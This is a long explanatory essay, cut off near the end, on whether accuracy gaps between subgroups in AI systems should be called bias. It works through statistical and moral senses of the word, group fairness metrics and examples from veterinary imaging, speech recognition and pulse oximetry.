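# Whether accuracy gaps between subgroups should be called bias

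## What the words bias, fairness and robustness mean in AI evaluation

AI systems are usually more accurate on some kinds of cases than on others. A subgroup accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between two kinds of cases or two groups of people. Researchers who measure these gaps increasingly call them "bias" or "unfairness", words also used for discrimination against people. Some of the disagreement about whether they should is ethical, but much of it comes from people using the same words in different technical senses.

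A program that reads chest X-rays of dogs might make more mistakes on bulldogs than on other breeds. Some of these mistakes may come from the bulldog X-rays themselves, which are hard for any reader to interpret. *Breed-Specific Variations in Vertebral Right Heart Index (VRHi)* reports that flat-faced breeds, along with Dachshunds, Pomeranians and a few others, often seem to have an enlarged right heart on an X-ray when ultrasound shows no enlargement. Other mistakes may come from the program's training data. *AI applications in veterinary digital health* warns that a tool trained on standard canine skull X-rays may misread the anatomy of an English Bulldog.

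Another example is a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes on one variety of English. The usual measure is word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared the error rates of 16 prominent systems, released between 2021 and 2025, on standard US or southern British English and on the accent with the highest error rate in each collection of recordings. Averaged over the systems, the difference ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. Most of those accents belong to people who learned English as a second language, but error rates can be high on native dialects too. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports word error rates between 28.5% and 56.4% for five systems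 on conversational African American English. The two systems with the highest error rates score 16–23% on their own benchmark, though benchmark recordings can differ from these conversations in more than dialect.

The last example is a chatbot that answers questions about common drugs well and questions about a rare drug badly. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) reviews earlier work in which language models answered questions about a fact more accurately when more training documents covered it. (Its own study concerns a different gap, between what a drug treats and its contraindications, the conditions in which a patient must not take it.) *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in programs that recommend prescriptions from hospital records. Most existing methods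 did poorly on rarely prescribed drugs and often failed to predict them at all. Many of these drugs treat severe conditions that have few other treatments, so missing them can endanger patients.

Current practice has no single name for these gaps. Kang and colleagues write of "prediction biases related to prescription frequency". *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses "disparate performance" and distinguishes it from representational harm, which concerns biased associations in a model's output. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) puts such gaps under "quality of service harm", a category worded for groups of people "along social categories". That wording covers the dialect speakers but not the bulldogs, and it is unclear whether it covers patients who need a rare drug.

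### What an average hides

Finding any of these gaps requires scoring the groups separately, which is called disaggregated evaluation. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) define it in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* as assessing and reporting performance separately for different groups of people. The term is no longer limited to groups of people. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) apply it to types of benchmark task and types of conversation in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. A slice is any subset of test cases that gets its own score, whether or not it corresponds to a group of people.

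The case for slicing is arithmetic. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 X-rays, 40 of them of bulldogs, and the program is right on 95% of the other dogs. Here is its overall accuracy if it is right on 60% of the bulldogs, and then if it is right on only 30%:

$$(960 \times 0.95 + 40 \times 0.60)/1000 = 93.6\%$$

$$(960 \times 0.95 + 40 \times 0.30)/1000 = 92.4\%$$

Accuracy on bulldogs has halved and the average has moved by 1.2 points.

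The same thing happens with real test sets. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) describes two systems for inflecting Japanese verbs that both got about 98% of the forms right, with the errors clustered in a few rare verb classes. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a medical example, in which an imaging model with high overall accuracy consistently misses a rare but aggressive subtype of cancer. Metzger and colleagues point to MMS, a speech recognition system that Meta evaluated on all of a large multilingual corpus. English is only part of that corpus, and minority accents make up a small part of the English recordings, so failures on them would barely change the average.

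The Japanese study also uses a score from fairness research, the disparity ratio, which is a slice's share of all the errors divided by its share of the data. In the first calculation above, bulldogs account for 16 of the 64 errors (25%) and 4% of the X-rays, which gives a ratio of 6.25. The formula is the same whether the slice is a race, a breed or a class of verbs. This is one way the vocabulary spreads, because researchers can apply the formula to a new subject unchanged and keep its name.

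Scores for small slices are imprecise. With only 40 bulldogs, the ordinary 95% margin of error around a score of 60% is about 15 points either way. Kawano and colleagues designed their method for this problem. It makes the estimate for a small slice more stable by using information from related slices, but it can't help when a slice is empty. For example, Güder, Kot and Szatmári (2026), in *Utility of the Heart-to-Single Vertebra Ratio*, tested commercial heart-measuring software on 93 dogs with valve disease from 34 breeds, but none was a bulldog, pug or Boxer. Equal scores across slices also don't prove fairness, since *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that they are an unreliable guide when the data reflect real-world disparities.

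### Four senses of "bias"

The oldest technical sense in play here belongs to statistics. An estimator is a rule for calculating an unknown quantity $\theta$ from data, and its bias is the gap between what it gives on average and the truth:

$$\text{Bias}(\hat\theta) = E[\hat\theta] - \theta$$

Statistical bias implies no moral judgement. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased, while one that is off by five kilos at random, as often up as down, is unbiased even though it is less accurate.

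Laboratories use "bias" in a closely related sense. Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues (2025) explain in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* that, in veterinary clinical pathology, the bias of a test is the difference between its results and a known standard. Sykes, Gordon and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Validation of deep learning enabled software MetronMind to measure vertebral heart size*. They compared software with a trained human reader on X-rays of 1,058 dogs, measuring each heart in units of the dog's own vertebrae, and found a mean bias of 0.08 vertebrae. This average is small partly because overestimates and underestimates cancel out, and in one dog in twenty the software and the reader differed by more than 0.70 vertebrae. Sykes and colleagues also excluded dogs with malformed vertebrae and did not examine the influence of breed,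 so a mean bias of 0.08 is compatible with a large accuracy gap on bulldogs or with none. If one vet reported that such a program has almost no bias and another that it is badly biased, they may not be disagreeing, because the first could mean its average error and the second its accuracy gap between breeds.

In machine learning, "bias" first meant a built-in preference that a learning algorithm needs. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, trace this use to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of data perfectly, and most of them are useless on new cases. The algorithm therefore has to favour some functions over others before it sees the data, for instance by considering only straight lines. This preference is called its inductive bias. The algorithm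 fits noise if the preference is too weak and fits the data poorly if it is too strong.

Most readers take "bias" in its moral sense. Hellström and colleagues connect this sense with legal language, where bias is "judgement based on preconceived notions or prejudices" rather than an impartial look at the facts. In the AI literature, social bias means systematic and unfair treatment of people because of a socially significant trait such as race or sex. The survey by Hellström and colleagues found that by 2020 the great majority of papers on bias in machine learning were about social discrimination.

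Philosophers have tried to find a single concept behind these uses. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) describes two candidates. On the functional account, which Johnson defends, a bias is whatever steers a system to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision's assumption that light comes from above is a bias in this sense, and mostly a helpful one. On Thomas Kelly's rival account, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, so calling something a bias is a criticism. An evaluator who writes "the classifier is biased against bulldogs" may mean either, but readers will probably understand it in Kelly's sense.

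Ordinary technical writing also mixes these senses. *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Neurology* uses "bias" in the sampling sense, for datasets that contain too many dogs of certain breeds. Hellström and colleagues describe a classifier that learned to recognise snowmobiles by the surrounding snow, and they call it biased against snowmobiles indoors. They add that the owner of a snowmobile shop might feel discriminated against if a search engine could not find the shop's products.

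### The group fairness metrics

Even in papers about people, "bias" can mean uneven performance across groups, such as a face recogniser that fails more often on women, or predictions that depend on group membership, such as a lending program that approves men more often. In *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) sorted 415 papers by which of these problems they dealt with. Several of the papers cited one problem as their motivation and then worked on the other.

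The distinction is easiest to see in group fairness metrics, which compare a system's predictions or errors across groups, with equality as the goal. Below, $Y$ is the true answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), $\hat Y$ is the system's prediction and $A$ is the group.

Demographic parity requires a positive prediction equally often in both groups:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1)$$

Equalized odds requires the same thing separately among people whose true answer is yes and among people whose true answer is no:

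$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Accuracy parity requires the system to be right equally often in both groups:

$$P(\hat Y=Y \mid A=0) = P(\hat Y=Y \mid A=1)$$

Calibration within groups applies to systems that produce a risk score $S$ between 0 and 1. Of the people who receive a score of 0.7, 70% should turn out to be positive, whichever group they belong to:

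$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=0) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=1) = s$$

Now suppose a program screens 100 people from each of two groups for a disease that half of each group has.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, and the program flags them | 45 | 30 |
| Ill, and the program misses them | 5 | 20 |
| Healthy, and the program flags them | 5 | 20 |
| Healthy, and the program clears them | 45 | 30 |

The program flags 50 people out of 100 in each group, so demographic parity holds exactly. Equalized odds fails because the program catches 90% of the ill in group 0 and 60% in group 1, and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in group 0 and 40% in group 1. Accuracy parity also fails, since accuracy is 90% in group 0 and 60% in group 1.

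So a program can be far worse for one group and still satisfy demographic parity, because $Y$ does not appear in the formula and whether the predictions are correct makes no difference. Conversely, a program that never made a mistake would violate demographic parity if the disease were twice as common in one group as in the other.

A subgroup accuracy gap is a failure of accuracy parity, a metric that counts all errors alike. The difference between kinds of error was central to the field's best-known dispute, over COMPAS, a program that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts, the news site ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as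 often. Accuracy parity therefore roughly held, but equalized odds did not. COMPAS's defenders correctly replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Computer scientists then proved that when the underlying rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can satisfy both sides' measures at once. Readers therefore learn little from the word "unfair" unless the evaluator names the metric.

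### Robustness and the long tail

Engineers have another vocabulary for the same gaps. Robustness is how well performance holds up when the cases differ from those that dominated training. Pacholec and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to detect lymphoma from samples taken at a specialist referral centre and then does worse in rural clinics, where the equipment, the staff and the mix of disease are different. (They distinguish this from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate tampering with the input.)

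Worst-group accuracy is a system's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, which is 60% in the table above. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* notes that it often falls far below the average. Some training methods are designed to raise it directly.

The long tail consists of the many kinds of cases that each appear rarely in the training data. In the hospital records that Kang and colleagues studied, a small set of drugs accounts for most prescriptions, and the rare drugs make up the tail.

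People who work on accuracy gaps use these terms in three ways. Some would call every systematic gap bias, whether it affects a dialect, a breed or a drug, because in each case the system fails in a pattern that an average hides. Others would reserve "bias" and "fairness" for wrongs to people, so lower accuracy on a dialect might qualify, but lower accuracy on bulldogs would not. Still others would treat all such gaps as robustness failures and long-tail errors, which engineers should find by testing one slice of the data at a time and fix like any other fault.

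## The case for calling every systematic gap bias

People who call every systematic gap bias usually start from a neutral definition of the word. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define it as deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral, legal or something else, and the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. For example, in the US employment figures they used, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, so both professions are statistically biased relative to the population. Whether either is morally biased depends on the right moral standard and on further facts, such as a history of discrimination against women.

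On this definition, a bias can be harmless or even useful. Danks and London point out that engineers often choose a statistically biased estimator because its results vary less on small samples. They also imagine a program for allocating healthcare whose developers deliberately train it on data that differ from the real population, so that it won't perpetuate an unjust status quo. The developers introduce a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. On Kelly's account, by contrast, calling something a bias is always a criticism.

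In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) define the term as systematic deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact, relative to some norm. Because the definition includes performance, it covers accuracy gaps. Their running example is a program that predicts which university students will succeed. Suppose the university measures students' needs partly through surveys handed out at the counselling service. Students who rarely go there will be scarce in the data, so the program will probably predict their results less well, and Fazelpour and Danks conclude that it will probably be biased against them. The definition applies because the program does systematically worse on these students, even though they are not a protected group and have no history of being persecuted. By the same reasoning, a program can be biased against bulldogs or against patients who need a rare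 drug.

Standards bodies also define the word broadly. In its AI vocabulary, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain "objects, people, or groups" compared with others, and it counts a prediction as a kind of treatment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its 2023 framework for managing AI risk, divides AI bias into systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive forms, and notes that each can occur without prejudice or any intent to discriminate. Some other definitions are narrower and count inaccurate performance as algorithmic bias, but only when it is linked to race, gender or another attribute of an individual or group.

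### Naming a gap before anyone understands it

The main argument for the broad usage is that an evaluator usually finds a gap before anyone knows what caused it or how much it matters. Danks and London list five sources of algorithmic bias, and any of them could explain why the X-ray program in the earlier example does worse on bulldogs.

| Source of bias | How it could produce the bulldog gap | Possible response |
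|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developers had few bulldog X-rays | Collect more |
| Algorithmic focus | The program ignores breed, although breed affects how a healthy heart looks | Give the program the dog's breed |
| Algorithmic processing | The learning algorithm smooths over unusual cases to avoid fitting noise | Adjust the smoothing |
| Transfer context | A clinic uses the program on bulldogs, although its developers built it for other breeds | Stop using it on bulldogs |
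| Interpretation | The vet reads a score for unusual heart shape as the probability of disease | Explain the score better |

All five would look the same on a results sheet. If evaluators could say "bias" only after they had found a fault or a wrong, they could not use the word when someone has to decide whether to investigate. But they could say "gap" instead, so this argument shows that a neutral word is useful and leaves open whether that word should be "bias".

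A similar argument applies to gaps that nobody has shown to be unjust. Danks and London observe that people often use statistical biases as a proxy for moral ones. The small number of women in aerospace engineering doesn't prove that anyone treated women unfairly, but it is a good reason to ask whether someone did. Fazelpour and Danks mention research that uses algorithmic bias as a signal of real-world biases that nobody had noticed. Evaluators would lose that signal if they had to establish an injustice before calling a gap bias.

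The remaining argument is that calling an accuracy gap "bias" may get evaluators to measure it, because the word already appears on many checklists and people take it seriously. Veterinary AI, where the gap may be between breeds, is a good place to test this because the patients are not people and writers in the field use the word freely.

### Bias against breeds and species

Heinlein (2026), in *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in veterinary medicine decision-making*, asks whether a system trained mostly on dogs and cats could be reliable for livestock or exotic pets. Heinlein also worries that a system trained mainly on data from urban clinics will be more accurate for the breeds common in cities. Heinlein then draws a parallel with human medicine, where ingrained bias can lead to unequal care for underrepresented groups, and argues that "the same is true of veterinary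 medicine".

This analogy combines a claim about causes with a claim about justice. The causal claim applies well to animals, since a program trained on few examples of a group will often be less accurate for that group, whether it consists of people or dogs. The claim about justice needs more support, and Heinlein gives some. Animals can't speak up about their own care, which may expose them to more harm from AI than human patients face. Accuracy gaps could also widen the difference in care between urban and rural areas, which would affect owners as well as their animals. But Heinlein reports no measured difference in accuracy between breeds.

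Other 2026 reviews have the same weakness. *AI applications in veterinary digital health* describes an "extreme bias toward species and breeds" in training data. Its figures come from a count of 22 research papers, of which 13 studied dogs and four studied livestock. The count shows where researchers have focused, but little about how accurate any program is on cows. Its example of a program that misreads an English Bulldog's skull is hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Neurology* also relies on a hypothetical case, in which a model trained mainly on flat-faced dogs does worse on long-nosed ones, but it makes the practical recommendation that future studies report performance by breed and disease severity.

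Companies that sell these programs almost never publish such figures. In *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, Brundage (2026) searched for clinical AI products sold to vets in North America, where no federal rule requires approval before they reach the market. The search ran for a week in November 2025 and covered conference exhibitor lists, business databases, app stores and Google. It returned 1,353 records, of which 71 were products that met the criteria. Brundage saved a copy of each vendor's website and scored it on 25 items, adapted mostly from standards for AI in human medicine. Vendors earned points only for specific, checkable claims, which excluded statements such as "tested on thousands of cases".

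The average score was 6.4%, and 45 of the 71 vendors disclosed nothing on the list. Only one vendor disclosed the species, breed, age and sex of the animals in its training data or gave performance by subgroup. It was one of the 47 that sell text-based products, such as tools for writing clinical notes. None of the 19 imaging software vendors said which breeds were in its training data, although seven gave some evidence that their product worked.

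Brundage worked alone, which makes the scoring less reliable, though a second blind pass over 14 of the vendors gave nearly the same results. The audit also covered only public documents, which is a more important limit because vendors may have breed-level results that they show to customers under a confidentiality agreement. The audit therefore shows that a vet choosing a product usually has no public figure for its accuracy on bulldogs, but it can't show that any product is worse on them.

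The audit also gives some support to the idea that the word "bias" prompts people to look for subgroup gaps. One of Brundage's 25 items is "bias evaluation", which the scorecard defines as checking for systematic underperformance on certain phenotypes (physical types). This item was adapted from human medicine, and it led an evaluator to ask 71 vendors about differences between kinds of animal. But in *Deep learning for diagnostic and clinical decision support in companion animals*, Guevara-Flores, López-Rojas and Vásquez–Coronel (2026) scored 57 studies for "risk of bias", which in reviews of this kind means the risk that a study's methods distorted its results. One of their six criteria asks whether the animals represented the target population, but none asks for accuracy by breed. So the word prompts people to look for subgroup gaps only when they already think "bias" includes such gaps.

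### What researchers have measured by breed

Published measurements of accuracy by breed are scarce, and the clearest ones concern tasks other than diagnosis. In *Automated landmark-based cat facial analysis and its applications*, Martvel, Lazebnik and colleagues (2024) tested a program that places 48 points on a photograph of a cat's face. They compared its points with those people had marked by hand on 1,662 photographs of 18 breeds. The error is the average distance between the program's points and the human ones, as a percentage of the distance between the outer corners of the cat's eyes. It ranged from 7.87% for the British Shorthair to 25.92% for the Oriental Shorthair.

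Martvel and colleagues also grouped the breeds by head shape. Long-headed cats had the highest average error, at 13.49%, compared with 11.27% for short-headed cats and 9.16% for those in between. The Oriental Shorthair accounts for nearly all of the difference in the long-headed group, since the other three long-headed breeds had errors between 9.4% and 9.8%. An evaluator who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that the program has trouble with long heads. The short-headed average is high mainly because of the Devon Rex, at 20.68%. Both breeds have very large ears, which may partly explain the errors, or the training data may have included few cats of either breed. The argument from timing applies to cases like this, where the gap is clearly large but its cause is still a guess.

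It is also unclear how much this gap matters. One use for the points is to recognise pain, and the fully automated version of that system was right 66% of the time. Martvel and colleagues could test it only on domestic short-haired females, so its accuracy on Oriental Shorthairs is unknown. In earlier research they describe, the faces of short-haired cats in pain could not be reliably distinguished from the neutral faces of other breeds. A program trained to recognise pain in short-haired cats might therefore wrongly detect it in healthy cats of another breed.

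For dogs, the most detailed figures come from programs that identify breeds. *Classification of Dog Breeds Using Convolutional Neural Network Models* (2024) reports accuracy above 95% on 76 of 120 breeds, but only 67% on English foxhounds, 66% on miniature poodles and 56% on Collies. Foxhounds look much like two other hounds, and the low scores for poodles and Collies may come from the variety of coats within each breed. On the 76 easiest breeds alone, accuracy reached up to 99.34%, which shows how much a headline figure can depend on which subgroups an evaluator includes.

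Clinical studies often have too few animals of each breed to show anything similar. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Automated Anatomical Landmark Detection and Saw Blade Size Prediction*, built a program that helps plan a knee operation by measuring an angle on an X-ray. On 94% of 200 X-rays, its measurement was within 4.8 degrees of the surgeon's, a common margin of disagreement between human readers. The dogs belonged to 14 breed groups, and Kim and colleagues note that a breed's build may affect how visible the relevant points are. The paper does not include a full table of results by breed, and one would have shown almost nothing about large dogs, since 57 of the X-rays were of Maltese dogs and only two were of dogs over 15 kg. Heinlein describes a comparison of commercial software with 11 radiologists, which also included too few animals (40 dogs and ten cats) for reliable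 scores by breed.

Another approach is to restrict a program to one breed. In *Dog facial landmarks detection and its applications for facial analysis*, Martvel, Zamansky and colleagues (2025) used only Labradors when they built detectors for facial movements such as blinking. They accepted that the detectors would have narrower use in return for more trustworthy results. Judged by its intended use on Labradors, such a detector may have no bias. If someone used it on pugs and it did badly, Danks and London would call that transfer context bias, and the responsibility would lie largely with the user.

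Any score by breed also depends on knowing the breed, and breed labels are often poor. Perez, He and colleagues (2025) reviewed the datasets behind claims that AI can identify a dog's breed from a photograph with over 90% accuracy. They found that the datasets define breed unreliably, and concluded that the predictions are not currently relevant to veterinary medicine. *Common recorded diagnoses in purebred vs. mixed-breed dogs* (2026) relied on what owners and vets had entered in South Korean clinical records, without genetic confirmation. It classed a dog as purebred if the entry named a breed and contained no word such as "mix" or "mongrel", so some crossbreeds may have been counted as purebreds.

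Wrong labels can hide a gap. Suppose again that the X-ray program is right on 60% of bulldogs and 95% of other dogs, and that one in five of the dogs labelled "bulldog" is really something else. If the program does as well on those dogs as on other non-bulldogs, the measured accuracy on "bulldogs" is

$$0.80 \times 60\% + 0.20 \times 95\% = 67\%$$

The measured gap is 28 percentage points when the true gap is 35, so a small measured gap between breeds is weak evidence that the true gap is small.

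The evidence for breed gaps in diagnosis is mostly indirect. *Breed-Specific Variations in Vertebral Right Heart Index (VRHi)* found that healthy dogs of some breeds look ill on an X-ray. Developers also have few examples of many breeds. Both facts make large gaps plausible, but the veterinary papers that warn of "bias" are mostly warning about something nobody has yet measured in a clinical product.

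### The pulse oximeter

In human medicine, pulse oximeters have a well-measured error that is both a statistical bias and a racial disparity. The device clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates blood oxygen from the light that comes out. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device tends to read too high on darker skin.

In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken at nearly the same time. When the oximeter showed 92–96%, which is usually reassuring, the blood sample showed a dangerously low level, under 88%, in 11.7% of cases among Black patients and 3.6% among white patients. In a second group, from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. A patient whose low oxygen goes unnoticed may not get treatment in time.

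*Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* (2026) mentions the oximeter alongside racial disparities in healthcare algorithms, and notes that the problem led regulators to reconsider their position. US guidance from 2013 recommended that manufacturers test an oximeter on at least ten people, with at least two of them or 15% of the group, whichever was larger, having dark skin. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers test on at least 150 people and check that accuracy is similar across skin tones.

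An engineer who calls this a calibration error and a doctor who calls it racial bias are describing the same readings. On the inclusive view, both can call it "bias", and the engineer can report the problem without first deciding whether anyone was wronged. The history also suggests that wording affects how much attention a problem gets. Laboratory researchers had reported the error by 2005, but it became widely known only after Sjoding's team published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*. The title was probably only part of the reason, because the Covid-19 pandemic had made oximeters far more important by then.

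The oximeter case gives the inclusive view only limited support. The patients were people, the gap followed race and the error could kill, so even someone who reserves "bias" for wrongs to people could use it here. The case shows that a statistical bias can also be a social one, but it gives no reason to use the same word for an error that affects only bulldogs.

### Whether so broad a word is any use

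An obvious objection is that if "bias" covers every kind of deviation, people won't know what to do when they find it. An engineer who hears that a program is biased doesn't know whether to collect more data, change the algorithm or warn customers. Danks and London make much the same complaint, writing that public debate has lumped so many problems together that "algorithmic bias" has "little coherent content", and that no single response could suit all of them.

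A broad word can also mislead. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) describes a program for detecting diabetic eye disease whose developers reported a fairness audit that compared good images with poor ones but did not compare demographic groups. Both comparisons are worth making, but the review warns against treating them as interchangeable. A hospital told only that the program had passed a fairness audit could easily assume that it worked equally well for Black and white patients.

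Danks and London would keep the broad word but ask anyone who calls a system biased to specify the standard and consider the source. Calling a system biased is then a little like calling a train late, which nobody can check without knowing the timetable. Someone reporting properly on the X-ray program might say that it is biased against bulldogs by 35 percentage points, by the standard of equal accuracy across breeds, and that the source is unknown. By another standard, such as how well a specialist reads the same bulldog X-rays, the program might not be biased. The engineer still doesn't know the remedy, but does know what to investigate and what would count as success.

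This is a good rule, but few people follow it. In the veterinary literature, "bias" can mean the number of studies on each species, the mix of breeds in a training set, or a difference in accuracy, and writers seldom name a standard. The review of 415 papers found a similar problem in research on fairness between people.

The inclusive view is also in tension with itself, because it defines "bias" neutrally but relies on the word's association with prejudice and injustice to convey urgency. Once a report gives the slice, the standard and the size of the gap, the word adds urgency but no information. If readers ignored the association, as the neutral definition requires, "biased against bulldogs" would alarm them no more than "less accurate on bulldogs", and evaluators would have little reason to prefer it.

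## The case for keeping bias and fairness for wrongs to people

Calling a system biased is usually an accusation. On the narrower view of the word, the accuser should be able to say whom the system harms, how, and why that is wrong.

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, found that researchers who study "bias" often don't explain whom it harms or how. They read all 146 papers they could find by May 2020 that analyse social bias in software for written language. They excluded papers about technical senses of the word, such as inductive bias, so all 146 were at least nominally about unfairness to people.

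They sorted each paper twice, once by the harm it gave as its motivation and once by the harm its method measured or reduced. Allocational harms arise when a system distributes loans, jobs or other goods unfairly. Representational harms arise when a system stereotypes a group, demeans it or fails to recognise it. A paper can appear in several rows of this table. The table leaves out 20 surveys and frameworks.

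| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a method for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms, including performance gaps between social groups | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or missing | 23 | 0 |

Of the 146 papers, 30 mentioned harms such as lost jobs or loans, but only four had a way to measure or reduce them. Thirty-two percent gave no apparent ethical reason for their work and often cited performance concerns instead. One machine translation paper observed that translations were better for sentences about men, but treated this as a quality problem and did not say whom it harmed.

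Blodgett and colleagues also compare six papers on African American English. Four of them, two co-written by Blodgett, showed that basic language tools work less well on text with features of the dialect, but did not explain why this matters. The other two found that programs for detecting abusive posts rate tweets in the dialect as more offensive. They explained that platforms may therefore remove more of these tweets, and that speakers may have to change how they write to avoid this. Blodgett and colleagues still fault all six for ignoring the history of prejudice against the dialect's speakers, because without that history the dialect looks like just another difficult kind of text.

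The survey shows that many authors left out their reasons, but the systems they studied may still have been harmful. Blodgett and colleagues don't object to calling a performance gap "bias" when it falls on a social group, since they list such gaps among the representational harms. But they want authors to explain why the gap is harmful.

Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes two cases that together show why discrimination has to involve harm. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned online students to virtual classes in alphabetical order, and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Students whose surnames began with Z waited two extra weeks for lessons, and the overwhelming majority of them were Chinese Canadian. Stinson also once supervised a university exam where students were divided by surname. Of the roughly 80 students in the room whose names began with Z,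 all but one were Asian, but they had the same desks, lighting and paper as everyone else. Alphabetical order sorted people by ethnicity in both cases, but only the schoolchildren have a complaint of discrimination, because only they were made worse off.

### Uneven performance and dependence on group

Even researchers who agree that they are studying unfairness to people may be studying different problems. Li and colleagues, whose review of 415 papers came up earlier, searched four machine learning conferences for titles containing "bias" or "fair", up to February 2025, and then followed the citations. They define two types of bias. The first is uneven performance across groups:

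$$\sup_{a,a',d}\left|\,d(\hat Y,Y \mid A=a)-d(\hat Y,Y \mid A=a')\,\right|>0$$

Here $d$ is any measure of performance, such as accuracy, and $\sup$ (the supremum) picks out the largest difference between any two groups on any measure. The second type is dependence of the predictions on group membership:

$$\sup_{a,a'}\left|\,P(\hat Y \mid A=a)-P(\hat Y \mid A=a')\,\right|>0$$

By one count, 253 papers dealt with uneven performance. Others dealt with dependence on an attribute, which is a failure of demographic parity. The data labelled the attribute in 246 of these papers, the attribute was known but unlabelled in eight, and the researchers did not know it in advance in 30. There were also 25 surveys, and some papers appear under both types.

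Some papers cite one problem as motivation but work on the other. *Turning a Blind Eye* (2018) tries to stop a neural network from relying on certain attributes, but gives uneven accuracy in face recognition as a motivation. *FairCal* (2022) tries to even out face recognition, but cites networks' reliance on such attributes, the problem *Turning a Blind Eye* worked on. A reader who followed these citations to find out what harm the methods prevent would go from one problem to the other and back again.

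Li and colleagues ran experiments on artificial data to show that either problem can occur without the other.

| | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | "Yes" predictions, group 1 | "Yes" predictions, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 100% | 65.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Second experiment | 86.0% | 86.0% | 35.9% | 64.6% |

In the first experiment, one group was rare in the training data and needed a different cut-off between "yes" and "no". The classifier learned the common group's cut-off and applied it to everyone, but demographic parity still held, as in the earlier disease-screening example. In the second experiment, group membership almost always matched the right answer during training, so the classifier used it to make predictions, and an auditor who compared only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

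The second result is narrower than it looks, though. The test data contained equal numbers of true yeses and true noes in each group, so the figures imply that the classifier found about 72% of the true yeses in group 1 and nearly all of them in group 2. Testing for equalized odds would have revealed this gap, which accuracy parity does not measure. Li and colleagues' first definition covers every measure of performance, including the share of true yeses found, so the second classifier also performs unevenly by their own definition.

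They found a similar blind spot with real photographs, using a classifier for blond hair. When hair colour and sex matched perfectly in the training photos, the average accuracy gap between men and women in a balanced test was close to zero, even though the classifier then relied on sex most heavily. A classifier that called every woman blond and no man blond would be right about half of each group in that test, so it would have no accuracy gap.

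These results are a good reason to say which problem one means, but a weaker reason to keep "bias" for wrongs to people, because neither definition mentions harm. The second even covers a program that recognises objects by their texture, and the first counts any difference, however small and whoever it favours. In an experiment on US census records, a classifier guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. It was correct for 85% of the women and 78% of the men, even after training on equal numbers of each. By the first definition it is biased against men, but nobody lost anything because of its guesses, so it is hard to say that it wronged anyone.

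### Stereotypes and accuracy gaps

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that a language model can stereotype a group without working badly for its members. They define association bias as systematic differences in how a model represents words for different groups, such as a stronger link between "man" and "doctor" than between "woman" and "doctor". Empirical fairness is their term for equal performance for the groups who use the model.

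The argument starts with a thought experiment. People in the north, east, south and west of a country speak the same language, but each region uses the name of one other region as an insult. Southerners, for example, say "northern" when they mean something bad. A program trained on these people's writing to detect positive and negative opinions will learn that "northern" is negative. Suppose an engineer removes this association to be fair to northerners. The change doesn't help northerners, because they never use the word, and it harms southerners, because the program now misses some of their complaints.

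Removing an association between a word and a group helps the group's members as users only if they use the word more than other people do, or use it differently. Cabello and colleagues collected evidence that other people often use such words more. In one study of Chinese social media, the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a writer was a young woman. Correcting how a model represents those names would do more for the fans' posts than for the stars'. Slurs that a group has reclaimed are an exception, since its members use them differently.

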